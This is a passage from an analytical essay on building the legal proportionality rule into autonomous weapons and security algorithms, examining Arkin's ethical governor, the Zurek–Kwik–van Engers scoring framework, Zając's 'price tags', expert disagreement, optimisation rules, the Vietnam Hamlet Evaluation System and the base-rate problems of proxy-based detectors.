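The best-known early proposal for building the law into a weapon is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin described in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The governor is separate software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It checks each proposal against coded rules, some of which forbid attacks, such as those on hospitals, while others require the robot to engage certain targets based on its orders. An attack can go ahead only if at least one rule requires it and none forbids it. The governor then searches for a weapon and a way of using it that keep the expected collateral damage acceptable for a target of that importance. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

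Arkin proposed a five-by-four grid of categories to relate harm to importance. Zając objects that, as with Wright's smaller grid, somebody has to decide which category a case falls into. Arkin also considered letting machines learn proportionality from human examples. Zając doubts that lawyers and ethicists could supply enough correctly solved cases, and prefers to give the machine direct instructions where possible.

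In Arkin's design, people write the rules, rank the targets and decide how much harm each rank permits. The governor only enforces their judgement of what is excessive. The design also depends on accurate perception, because a rule against attacking hospitals fails if the robot classifies a hospital as a barracks. Zurek and colleagues criticise a later version of Arkin's work for having no mechanism to connect its rules to software that learns from data, which is the kind of software that would have to recognise the hospital.

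### The framework of Zurek, Kwik and van Engers

Zurek and colleagues try to make that connection with a framework based on NATO's targeting procedure. Each "decision" is a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and method of delivery, and it receives two main scores. Military advantage (MA) combines narrower values such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy's activity. Incidental harm (IH) covers harm to civilians' lives, health, possessions and infrastructure.

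The first half of the system prepares these scores. One module lists the available decisions, another removes those aimed at people or objects that nobody may attack, a third predicts the possible results of each remaining decision along with their probabilities, and a fourth scores the results. These modules may use machine learning that nobody can fully explain. The second half consists of five explicit tests, so that an investigator can see why a decision passed or failed:

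- If two targets offer a similar advantage, the system must choose the one with less expected harm.
- The harm must not be excessive relative to the advantage (the proportionality test).
- The decision must have the best balance of advantage and harm among those available (the minimisation test).
- The decision must meet the commander's goals, such as a minimum level of advantage.
- The weapon must not be one that treaties forbid.

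The system then ranks whatever has passed by military advantage.

An earlier paper by the same researchers states the proportionality test most simply. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, count a decision as legal if

IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the largest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose that IH is the number of expected deaths, that MA runs from 0 to 10, and that p is 2. A headquarters scored at 9 would then justify up to 18 deaths and a lookout post scored at 1 would justify up to 2. The strike on the headquarters, with 16 expected deaths, passes, and the one on the lookout post, with 14, fails. The formula handles both cases better than the cut-off did.

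But I made up p, and the researchers don't supply a value for it either. The right value also depends on the scale for advantage. If somebody rescored targets from 0 to 100 and left p at 2, every target would justify ten times as many deaths as before. The choice of zero can also change which attack has the lower ratio of deaths to advantage. Suppose attack A would kill 2 people for 2 points of advantage, and attack B would kill 6 people for 8 points. B has the lower ratio, 0.75 against 1. Adding 2 points to every advantage score gives A the lower ratio, 0.5 against 0.6. So the scores need a meaningful zero and a meaningful unit, and nobody has shown that military advantage has either.

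The minimisation test uses the same ratio, so it can select an option that causes more harm than another. Suppose a small bomb would kill 1 civilian for 4 points of advantage, and a large one would kill 2 for 10 points. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.2, so the test selects the large bomb. Kwik and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that a commander need not give up too much advantage to reduce harm. That is a good answer if the small bomb might not disable the target, but if 4 points would be enough for the mission, the second death is hard to reconcile with the duty of precaution.

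The order of the tests also causes a problem. Read literally, the 2023 version compares each decision with every other available one, including those that fail a different test. An attack on an isolated truck that harms nobody would have the best balance. If that attack then fails the test of the commander's goals because the truck is too minor a target, the system has no acceptable decision left, even when a lawful attack on a depot was available. Applying the goals and treaty tests first would fix this.

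The 2023 paper also appears to contain a slip in its proportionality test. It replaces harm with a score for civilian well-being, Civ, which falls as harm rises, and gives the test as MA ≤ p × Civ. Under that rule, a strike becomes harder to approve as its military advantage grows. The earlier paper states the relationship correctly.

The framework handles uncertainty with expected values, multiplying the score of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. A strike with a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of killing 100 people has an expected toll of 10, the same as a strike that is certain to kill 10. Many commanders would want to know which of the two they were approving. The framework also lets designers ignore results below some probability. If they ignored anything under 1%, the calculation would leave out a 0.5% chance of bursting a dam and killing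 1,000 people, which amounts to 5 expected deaths.

Averaging Civ can also go wrong if Civ is literally the inverse of harm. A strike that is equally likely to kill 1 person or 19 has an expected toll of 10. But the average of 1/1 and 1/19 is about 0.53, the same score as a strike certain to kill 1.9 people. The system would treat the strike as about a fifth as harmful as it is. Designers can avoid this by averaging the harm before inverting it. A later position paper on the framework, *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), returns to how to combine uncertainty with the scoring of results.

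Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is scoring the results, not comparing the scores. In their view, either a commander can score the results or the system can, using a formula people wrote or a model trained on examples people labelled. They leave open whether writing the formula or labelling the examples amounts to human control. In either case, the commander remains legally responsible for the attack.

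### Zając's three routes

Zając accepts that machines cannot judge whether harm is excessive, and asks when people could make that judgement for them in advance. He proposes three ways to do this.

The simplest approach is to use the weapons only where proportionality is not an issue. Few civilians are present in most naval battles, almost all air combat, and some deserts and fortified zones. Elsewhere, precautions may remove the risk to civilians, because an army can accept losing a machine and so can have it hold fire until any doubt is resolved. People still have to decide which areas are empty of civilians and keep checking that they stay empty.

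For attacks on specific, important targets, senior officers can set the limit beforehand. They assess the advantage of destroying a rail link, decide how many civilian deaths would be excessive, and give the machine that number. Just before attacking, the machine estimates the collateral damage itself and stops if the estimate is over the limit. Zając compares this to a pilot who carries out a strike under limits that commanders have set. He adds that the pilot might deliberately underestimate the damage to let the strike go ahead, whereas the software has no motive to. However, the officers' assessment can become outdated. A rail link will probably matter as much tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may have no military value within an hour.

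The most controversial route is the "price tag". Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian lives it is acceptable to risk to destroy a generic tank or artillery piece in a given sector. A machine could then attack any tank it found there if its estimate of the risk to civilians was within that limit. Zając expects the machine to be more cautious than a human crew because it would count only the value of a generic tank, not the extra value of one in a crucial position.

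The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso rejects price tags because they make proportionality merely quantitative. He cites Louise Doswald-Beck's remark that nobody can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając accepts that nobody can defend an exact figure such as 241, but he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is excessive and that killing one usually isn't. If even such judgments were impossible, he says, commanders and judges could not apply the rule at all. He also compares price tags to the formulas used to decide who received COVID vaccines first, which few people would have wanted to replace with each doctor's intuition.

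This reply shows that some prices are clearly too high, but it leaves open everything between 1 and 100, and the machine needs a single number. Setting the price at 1 would fit Haque's stricter standard. Price tags are also not always cautious. Zając concedes that a machine may fail to recognise an abandoned tank, in which case it could kill civilians for almost no advantage while staying within the price. A price is also still a kind of cut-off. Varying it by type of target is an improvement, but a tank about to fire on a city has the same price as one waiting for spare parts.

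### How far experts agree

All of these proposals need somebody to supply a number, and experts are the obvious people to ask. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliable their answers would be. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's article on the study, *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. The researchers gave them two wartime scenarios and asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

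The experts disagreed. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers did, and the level of agreement differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, among academics as well as officers. The missing quantity is p, which Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described as a coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of civilian casualties. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said.

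However, *Unreliable Protection* reports that academics and officers, unlike laypeople, did well at adjusting their answers to the facts that ought to matter. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics on targeted killings, likewise found that judgements of proportionality responded to legally relevant facts. Experts largely seem to know in which direction a consideration should change the answer, but not what the answer should be.

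Disagreement among experts is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train a model on their judgement. Three experts might consider the same strike and say they would accept at most 2, 10 and 60 civilian deaths. A model trained in the usual way, to minimise squared error, would learn to answer 24, the average, which none of the experts gave. Training it to minimise absolute error would give 10, the median. The technical choice of squared over absolute error therefore more than doubles the permitted deaths in this example.

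Yes-or-no labels hide the experts' disagreement. If the strike is expected to kill 12 people, two of the three experts would call it excessive. A benchmark that records the majority view would mark "excessive" as correct, but a different panel could reverse the mark. If the benchmark instead compares the system's answer with that of a randomly chosen expert, no fixed answer can score above 67% on this case. A high score would show that the system's answers match those of the people who wrote the labels. An army could raise its system's score by choosing a panel of officers who share its tolerance for casualties.

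Designers could still use what experts agree on. A benchmark could test whether a system permits less harm when the target becomes less valuable, and whether it rejects killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank. It could also keep every expert's answer, to show a commander that the panel's limits ranged from 2 to 60.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up article by some of the researchers, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which concerns the character of the person deciding. Amichai Cohen, of the Israel Democracy Institute, would instead look at what a force did before deciding to attack and how it investigated the harm afterwards, both of which an investigator can check, unlike a ratio.

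### Do numbers displace judgement?

Dorsey thinks it is a mistake to look for a number at all. She argues that proportionality depends on context, and that the legal decision is difficult by design because so much is at stake. With a cut-off, civilian deaths become acceptable up to a limit, and once 15 are allowed, a commander may no longer feel that 14 need explaining. In her view, AI would extend this reliance on numbers by producing more figures, faster, and making them seem precise.

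Part of Dorsey's argument concerns anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to pull later judgements towards it. If software forecasts 8 deaths and a drone then shows children in the courtyard, the commander may revise the figure to 10, even though a fresh assessment would have given 20. She also expects commanders who keep following recommendations to lose the skill of making the assessment themselves. These effects are plausible, but her policy note reports no experiment comparing commanders who saw such a figure with commanders who didn't.

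Her later article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), traces the habit of quantification to the Vietnam War, when the American military scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores were unreliable because they rested on subjective reports and manipulated data. Dorsey also argues that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and while they assess proportionality. I think this is the strongest part of her case, because a user whose system begins with a permitted number of deaths has less reason to keep looking for ways to kill fewer people.

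The main reply is that the judgement she wants to protect is not very reliable. De Wijze and colleagues found that experts given the same scenario did not reach similar conclusions, so the number of civilian deaths permitted in an attack depends partly on which officer is on duty. The errors are also unlikely to cancel out. Zając cites evidence that commanders overestimate the advantage of their preferred plans and value their own troops above enemy civilians. The legal scholar Judith Gardam observed in 1993 that the rule's imprecision favours the military.

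Other people can at least examine an explicit figure. Lawyers can ask why the value assigned to a tank rose from 2 to 5 in a particular week, and whether anyone approved the change. Readers can spot the reversed inequality in Zurek and colleagues' paper because it is in print, whereas a commander with the same confusion might never reveal it. This benefit depends on the force keeping its records and letting someone independent read them. A wrong figure can also do more damage than one officer's poor judgment, because every unit that uses the software will apply it.

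Dorsey's objection is weakest against the collateral damage estimate, because investigators can check that forecast after a strike. They can compare a forecast of 8 deaths with the actual death toll and correct the population table if it was wrong. They can't correct p this way, because the death toll doesn't show how many deaths the target was worth.

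## Objective, constraint or veto: ways to build the aim into an algorithm

A program that estimates casualties and scores usefulness for each option still needs a rule for turning the two numbers into a recommendation. Zurek and colleagues divided harm by advantage. Designers can combine the numbers in several other ways, and the choice can change the recommendation even when the estimates stay the same.

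In a hypothetical case, an armed group has hidden a rocket launcher in a yard between houses. The commander can strike now, strike after the neighbours have gone to work, or do nothing. Waiting has a lower value than striking now because the group may move the launcher in the meantime. If the commander does nothing, the group's rockets will kill one person on average.

| Option | Value | Deaths caused by own force | Deaths caused by the threat | Total expected deaths |
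|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait, then strike | 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the formulas below, V(a) is the value of option a, and D(a) is its total expected deaths, from the last column.

### Five forms of the aim

A weighted sum deducts a penalty for each expected death. The program recommends the option with the highest

V(a) − λD(a)

where λ is the penalty in points. With a penalty of 1, striking now scores 7, waiting scores 6.5 and doing nothing scores −1, so the program recommends the strike. With a penalty of 2, the scores are 4, 6 and −2, and it recommends waiting. The recommendation changes at a penalty of 1.2, and no fact about the launcher or the houses can tell the designer which side of 1.2 to choose. An attack scores above zero only if its ratio of deaths to value is below 1/λ, so λ is the coefficient p turned upside down,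 and it is just as hard to justify. A large enough value can also outweigh any number of deaths. At 2 points per death, a target worth 100 points would justify a strike expected to kill 50 people.

A cap sets a maximum instead of a price:

maximise V(a) subject to D(a) ≤ c

With a cap of 2 deaths, the program recommends waiting, but with a cap of 3 it recommends striking now, because it doesn't count the 2.5 lives that waiting would save. With a cap of 0.4, no option qualifies, since even doing nothing leaves one expected death, and the designer has to decide what the program does in that case. A non-combatant cut-off value is a cap of this kind when strikes above it are forbidden outright.

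A cap on deaths across a whole campaign makes the program trade deaths for points at a rate nobody specified. Suppose the commander faces ten identical launchers and may cause no more than 10 deaths in total. Waiting every time would cause 5 deaths. But the program would recommend striking at once in two cases and waiting in eight, which would cause exactly 10. It would accept 5 extra deaths to gain 6 points, or 1.2 points per death.

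Strict priority removes the tradeoff. The program first finds the lowest expected number of deaths and uses value only to break ties:

maximise V(a) among the options with the lowest D(a)

This rule picks waiting if all deaths count, but doing nothing if only deaths caused by the commander's own force count, because the calculation then leaves out the person the rockets kill. The weighted sum is less sensitive to which deaths count. Even if only the force's own killings count, it favours waiting over doing nothing unless the penalty exceeds 14 points per death.

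Strict priority also makes tiny differences decisive. A plan with a value of 1 and 0.49 expected deaths would beat waiting, though no casualty estimate is accurate to a hundredth of a death. A designer could treat options within 0.2 deaths of the lowest as tied, but this brings back a small tradeoff. Strict priority can still give the wrong answer in policing, where it looks closer to the necessity standard. If a gunman has a 90% chance of killing a hostage, shooting him results in one expected death and holding fire results in 0.9. The program would recommend holding fire, whereas the necessity standard would allow an officer to shoot if nothing less would stop the gunman.

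A limit on the probability of harm addresses the spread of possible results, which an average hides:

maximise V(a) subject to P(more than h deaths) ≤ ε

Here h is a number of deaths and ε is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. Suppose the immediate strike has a 10% chance of setting off stored rockets and killing 30 people, and otherwise kills nobody. Waiting has a 50% chance of killing one person. A rule that allows at most a 20% chance of any death would permit the immediate strike and forbid waiting. A rule that allows at most a 5% chance of more than five deaths would forbid the strike and permit waiting. Both rules sound cautious, so a designer needs to check the worst results each one permits.

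Finally, a veto blocks some recommendations whatever their value:

maximise V(a) among the options that no rule blocks

Under a veto that forbids any strike while a camera shows children in the yard, the program drops the immediate strike and recommends waiting. Arkin's ethical governor worked partly in this way. A veto doesn't require anyone to assign a numerical value to a death, and it often requires no forecast of deaths, only a condition that somebody can check. However, the program ignores any harm that the rules don't mention, including harm that results from the veto itself. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a report for the American research organisation CNA, describes a ban that caused such harm. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few of the shots had harmed civilians. The ban took away one of the only ways soldiers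 had to warn people, and civilian harm rose overall.

The launcher example assumes that the program knows how many people will die under each option. In practice, a designer has to estimate the effects of decisions from records of past ones. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024) tried to do this in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, using a form of probability limit. They studied a system that American commanders used when choosing where to bomb in Vietnam.

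### How the Hamlet Evaluation System worked

The United States and South Vietnam set up the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) in 1967 to rate how secure each hamlet was from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the south. At first, American district advisers graded hamlets from A to E by their own judgement. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match actual conditions, so the United States hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective version.

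The economists Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the new algorithm from archived computer tapes and uncatalogued documents. It turned 169 questions into one score as follows:

1. Advisers and their staff answered questions about a hamlet's security, politics and economy, partly by interviewing residents.
2. The program grouped most of the questions into 19 topics, such as enemy military activity and public health. For each topic, it started by treating the five grades, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely. It then used Bayes's rule to update those probabilities with each answer.
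3. It gave an A 5 points, a B 4, and so on down to 1 for an E. It averaged the points according to the probabilities and rounded the result to the nearest whole number.
4. Decision tables combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until a single score from 1 to 5 remained. The two-way table took the average and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 gave a 4.

For example, suppose the advisers report no attack this month, an answer with a probability of 90% in an A hamlet, 80% in a B, 60% in a C, 40% in a D and 30% in an E. The probabilities of the five grades would go from 20% each to about 30%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 10%. The average would be 3.53 points, which rounds to 4.

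The real probabilities came from a survey of military field officers, whose answers varied widely. The designers discarded answers more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. Planners could not tell from a hamlet's score how much the officers had disagreed.

Air force planners gave hamlets with low scores a higher priority for strikes, though they also considered enemy movements, the safety of friendly forces and other factors. The score measured insecurity, but did not estimate how many residents a strike would kill or whether it would make the hamlet safer.

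### What happened to the hamlets that were bombed

Dell and Querubin used the rounding to measure the effects of the strikes. A topic score of 4.49 became a 4 and a score of 4.51 became a 5, so two nearly identical hamlets could get different final scores. In the quarter after scoring, the share of months with air or artillery fire near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it. The average for all hamlets in the sample was 28%. The two groups had been similar beforehand, and the score had no detectable direct effect on where ground troops went, so later differences between the groups were probably due to the strikes.

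The strikes were counter-productive. Dell and Querubin estimate that going from no strikes to the average level raised the probability that a village had a local guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38%. The same increase raised the probability of an attack on local forces, officials or civilians by 9 points and cut the probability that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. The bombing also lowered the hamlet's next score, which made more bombing likely, so planners who relied on the score could have mistaken the damage from their own strikes for a need for more.

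These estimates apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower score. They provide little evidence about strikes on important targets for which planners had detailed intelligence, and they don't measure civilian deaths. American counts of enemy dead were exaggerated and included civilians, so Dell and Querubin drew no firm conclusion from them about how many insurgents the strikes killed.

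### A new rule with a limit on risk

Jia and colleagues asked whether data from the time could have produced a better scoring rule. They introduced average conditional risk so that they could limit the share of the population in groups that the new rule was expected to leave worse off. In symbols, that share is

P( E[u(new) | X] < E[u(old) | X] )

where u is a score for how good the outcome is and X is the set of characteristics that defines a group. They illustrate it with two groups of equal size:

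| Rule | Outcome for group A | Outcome for group B | Average outcome | Average conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| New rule I | 4 | −2 | 1 | 50% |
| New rule II | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

A program that maximised the average would rank the two new rules equally. A 10% limit on average conditional risk would exclude rule I.

The measure counts the people in groups that lose, but not how much they lose. If rule I gave group A 202 points and took 200 from group B, the average would still be 1 and the risk would still be 50%. The result also depends on how the designer divides people into groups. If the designer merged A and B, rule I would carry no risk by this measure, because the merged group gains 1 point on average.

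Since nobody knows the true effects of a new rule, Jia and colleagues fitted a statistical model that produces many versions of those effects, each consistent with the data. For each region and each possible new score, the program calculates two numbers. The benefit b is the average gain, across all the versions, from replacing the region's old score with the new one. The risk r is the share of versions in which the change makes the region worse off. The program then looks for the scoring rule that solves

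maximise the average of b subject to the average of r ≤ ε

ε limits the average chance of making a region worse off, whereas the probability limit in the launcher example applies to the chance of a given number of deaths.

Jia and colleagues show the effect of the limit with another two-group example. In the first group, a change has an expected benefit of 10, with a standard deviation of 10, and about a 16% chance of doing harm. In the second, it has an expected benefit of 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and a chance of harm under 0.1%. If the groups are the same size and the limit is 5%, the program has to give up the larger but less certain benefit and can make the change only in the second group, because including the first would raise the average risk to about 8%.

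In simulations with scarce data (50 to 500 observations), a limit of about 5% often produced a better average outcome than no limit, because it stopped the program from acting on chance patterns.

But keeping the old rule counts as zero risk, however harmful that rule is. The strictest limit would have left the HES tables, and the bombing they encouraged, almost unchanged. A limit on average conditional risk therefore suits a designer who has reason to trust current practice, but Dell and Querubin's results gave little reason to trust the old rule.

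For the reanalysis, Jia and colleagues used 1,954 regions, including 1,024 that American commanders had targeted in the last quarter of 1969. They measured success by three yes-or-no outcomes from January 1970: whether a region was safe, whether its economy was doing well and whether its civic life was healthy. They analyzed each outcome separately. To keep the system easy to inspect, they changed only its decision tables, not its structure. They also required that a better input never lead to a worse final score.

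Jia and colleagues first relearned only the last table, which combines a military, a political and a socioeconomic score. With a limit of 10%, the new table generally rated regions as more secure than the old one had, and it gave less weight to the military score and more to the socioeconomic one. They then let the program change the tables at every level, which allows 5^150 combinations before the requirement about better inputs rules some out. They ran a random search 2,000 times and kept the best result. Socioeconomic topics again gained weight for all three outcomes. Enemy military activity and presence lost a lot of weight when the goal was a better economy or civic life.

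A higher security score meant a lower priority for strikes, so the learned rule would probably have led to less bombing. This fits Dell and Querubin's finding that the bombing backfired.

### Limits of the reanalysis

None of the three outcomes measures deaths. If a strike killed a fifth of a hamlet's residents and drove out the guerrillas, an adviser could truthfully report the next month that the hamlet was safe, and the strike would count as a success. The reanalysis may have favoured less bombing only because bombing also damaged security and the economy. In a war where bombing improved security, the same method could recommend more of it.

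Some of the outcome data also came from the HES, so errors by the same advisers could affect both the inputs and the measure of success. Dell and Querubin found similar effects in military records and public opinion surveys, so reporting errors are less likely to explain their results.

A harder problem is that the old rule was deterministic. Regions with identical inputs always got the same final score, so the data can't show what would have happened if one of them had got a different score. Jia and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that effects change smoothly from one region to similar ones. When they assumed more smoothness, the program changed the scores more, but in the same direction. In their simulations, assuming more smoothness also increased the true share of people in groups that the new rule made worse off. The 10% limit therefore applies to the risk that the model calculates,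 and the true risk could be higher.

The two studies also disagree about whether anyone used the 1969 scores. Jia and colleagues treat the last quarter of 1969 as the system's first quarter of use. Dell and Querubin describe 1969 as a pilot in which the computer produced scores but nobody sent them to planners. They find that those scores had no effect on later bombing. If Dell and Querubin are right, a region's score in late 1969 could hardly have influenced its condition in January 1970. The model's estimates would then reflect differences between the regions themselves, and the reanalysis would demonstrate the method but give little evidence about the effects of changing the scores.

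Jia and colleagues also assume that one region's score does not affect another region's outcome. Dell and Querubin offer some support, since they found few signs that bombing one village changed security nearby. But they also report that corps commanders planned most strikes in advance, from a quota of flights. If every region's score had risen by one point and the quota had stayed the same, commanders might have bombed much the same places. Fewer strikes would have required a smaller quota, and changing the decision tables could not have reduced it.

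### Narrower protective tasks

Lewis and Ilachinski propose a less ambitious use of AI. They would not ask a program to find the plan with the best overall balance of value and deaths. They would give it specific tasks that protect civilians, and they suggest four to start with:

- The program watches the area around a target and alerts the crew if people enter it.
- It compares new images with those behind the collateral damage estimate and points out changes, such as extra cars beside a building.
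- It warns the crew when the vehicle they are following is no longer the one they identified earlier.
- It recognises protective symbols, such as a red cross or red crescent, and alerts the operator or the chain of command.

The proposal draws on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Failure to notice people entering the target area was among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent American operations. Drone crews often zoom in just before firing, which makes it harder to see someone approaching from the side. Some crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire. Software could keep watching the wider area while the crew concentrates on the target.

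In about half of the incidents, the people whom American forces in Afghanistan targeted were themselves civilians, although the forces had assumed that civilians usually died because they were near a genuine target. A program that counts only bystanders in D(a) would miss the deaths of targeted civilians, and would also count the attack's military value as a benefit.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the launcher in the yard is really a length of drainpipe and the man beside it a plumber. The immediate strike then has an expected value of 8 and 3.2 expected deaths, so with a penalty of 1 it scores 4.8. If waiting would let the crew discover the mistake and call off the attack, waiting has an expected value of 5.6 and 0.4 expected deaths, and scores 5.2. The program would now recommend waiting at the same penalty that earlier led it to recommend the strike. (This leaves out any threat from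 a real launcher elsewhere.)

Narrow tasks are preferable to open-ended ones because people can check how well a program does them. Testers can play a program 200 recordings in which someone walks into the target area and count how often it raises the alarm. They can't test in this way whether a program chose the plan with the fewest deaths, because they would need to know what would have happened under the other plans. Lewis and Ilachinski give a different reason, arguing that AI suits narrow, well-defined problems and is a poor fit for open-ended work such as devising a different plan of attack. Their reason is weaker now, because they were judging the AI of 2022 and newer systems can do more.

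Designers could also turn an alert into a veto by having the program hold back a recommendation to fire until someone has looked at the new arrivals. Lewis and Ilachinski think AI might be able to pause in this way, which they call "tactical patience" when soldiers do it. In one of their examples, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. Nothing required an immediate attack, so the crew moved to get a better view and saw that the two were children.

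The alerts would leave several problems unsolved. A program that detects new arrivals cannot determine whether the original target was a fighter, and in the helicopter case nobody new had arrived. A building may be protected even if it has no red cross, and a red cross doesn't prove that a site is protected, because the site may have lost its protection or fighters may be misusing the symbol. After an alert about extra cars, the commander must still decide whether the additional expected harm is excessive.

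The alerts also depend on a good initial estimate. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, armed forces did not use the results of strikes to correct their models of collateral damage. If an estimate missed a family sheltering in the basement, a program could still accurately report that nothing had changed since the estimate was made.

Even perfect alerts would not guarantee fewer deaths overall, because an armed force might respond by carrying out more strikes. Much of this technology can also help find people to attack. Lewis and Ilachinski's examples of computer vision that could help protect civilians include Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose tools identify potential targets in drone footage.

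Armed forces would also have to want the protective versions. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they saw no military anywhere seeking equipment to reduce civilian harm. In their account, militaries bought even precision-guided weapons to hit military targets more effectively, though militaries often cite these weapons as a protection for civilians.

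## What security systems are trained to predict

The rules in the previous section require a forecast of deaths for each option, and few security systems produce one. A targeting program scores how closely a man resembles known fighters, a camera system detects objects shaped like guns, and a police model estimates whom officers will arrest. Each system predicts a proxy, a quantity that developers can measure and use in place of deaths, so it can predict very well without reducing killing.

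### Why developers settle for proxies

A machine-learning program learns from labelled examples, and there are too few deaths for it to learn to predict them. Even Orlando's police, who kill people at an unusually high rate, killed only 7 in 2025. A model trained on that year's calls could be almost perfectly accurate by predicting that nobody would ever die. Any other pattern it found in 7 cases, such as most of them happening on a Thursday, would probably be a coincidence.

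Labels are a harder problem than numbers. To help avoid needless deaths, a model would have to learn which deaths were needless, and no police database records that. Recording it would require knowing what would have happened if the officer had stayed behind his car door, which nobody observed. Courts examine a few cases closely, but only to decide whether the officer acted lawfully, and in the Barnes case they had not decided that nine years after the shooting.

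Developers therefore turn to what institutions already record, such as arrests, complaints and intelligence files. These records partly describe the institution itself. For example, an arrest requires an officer to be there, so a map of drug arrests partly shows where police patrol. The records also suffer from selective labels, which means that they show only the outcome of the decision that was taken. Officers learn whether a car contained a gun only if they search it. The problem is worst in targeting, because once a strike has killed a man, nobody can observe whether he would have gone on to harm anyone.

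### Why the highest scores contain the largest errors

Users of these systems usually act on the cases with the highest scores, which makes the errors worse. A score is the true risk plus an error. Suppose that the errors average zero and have nothing to do with the true risk, and that both follow bell curves. If someone scores d points above the average, the expected error in that score is

d × Var(error) / (Var(true risk) + Var(error))

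where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the errors vary as much as the true risk does, half of the excess is error. A man who scores 40 points above the average is then probably only about 20 points more dangerous than the average person. If the errors vary four times as much, he is probably only 8 points more dangerous.

An army that strikes the 100 people with the highest scores selects people whose scores have large positive errors. The average error over the whole population therefore understates the error for the people the army strikes.

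Statisticians can correct for this by shrinking every score towards the average, provided they can estimate the size of the errors. But if they shrink all the scores by the same proportion, the order and the top 100 stay the same. Even more accurate scores would still forecast arrests, so if officers in one neighbourhood make twice as many arrests for the same conduct, its residents will remain near the top of the list.

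### How acting on a score confirms it

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance the police have recorded 60 offences in the east and 40 in the west. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol records one offence a week wherever it goes. If a program sends all ten to the district with more recorded crime, the totals after ten weeks are 160 and 40. The east's share has risen from 60% to 80%, and the program's forecast that the east would have more recorded crime has come true.

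Dividing the patrols in proportion to the records is less extreme but doesn't correct the mistake. Six patrols go east and four go west, and after ten weeks the totals are 120 and 80, so the east still appears to have 60% of the crime. To find out that the districts are equal, the police would have to collect some data independently of the score, for example by sending one patrol to each district every week and comparing only what those two patrols found.

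The same feedback loop can occur in war, as it did with the hamlet scores in Vietnam. If an armed force records every man it kills as a fighter, its targeting program will appear to be nearly always right, even if some of them were civilians.

### Ten guns in a million scans

Rare events cause trouble even when the label is correct and nobody's actions affect the data. Imagine a weapon detector that catches every gun and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the scans that show none. Out of one million scans, ten show guns. The detector raises 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,990), so the chance that any given alarm is real is

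10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

The vendor can truthfully advertise the detector as 99.9% accurate even though an officer responding to an alarm has a 99% chance of finding no gun. For half of the alarms to be real, the vendor would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000 scans.

Each alarm may send armed responders, who may kill someone. Suppose officers kill someone in one of every 10,000 false alarms. The 1,000 false alarms would then cause 0.1 expected deaths. To break even, the 10 true alarms must together prevent at least 0.1 deaths, or one death per 100 guns detected. The system may well achieve this, but the vendor's accuracy figures don't measure it, because it depends on what happens after the alarm.

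Human review can increase the share of alarms that are true. If reviewers cancel 99% of the false alarms and mistakenly cancel 5% of the true ones, about 10 false alarms and 9.5 true ones remain. This works only if responders hear about the cancellations.

The systems discussed below all have a gap between what they measure and what their users want:

| System | What it scores or detects | What its users want |
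|---|---|---|
| Omnilert | Objects in camera footage that look like guns | Fewer school shootings |
| ShotSpotter | Sounds that resemble gunfire | Quicker help and less gun violence |
| Strategic Subject List | A person's risk of involvement in gun violence | Fewer shootings |
| Officer-risk models | An officer's risk of a recorded incident | Less harm by police |
| Gospel | Buildings linked to armed groups | More military targets |
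| Lavender | A person's resemblance to members of armed groups | Strikes on fighters |
| Where's Daddy? | A listed person's arrival at home | A chance to strike that person |

### A false gun alert at a school

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from Omnilert to detect objects resembling firearms on their cameras. Omnilert's staff check the alerts that pass a threshold and forward some to the school system. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) summarises a review of the results by Maryland's education inspector general. Monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce 400 alerts to the schools, fewer than 4 of which would require notifying the police.

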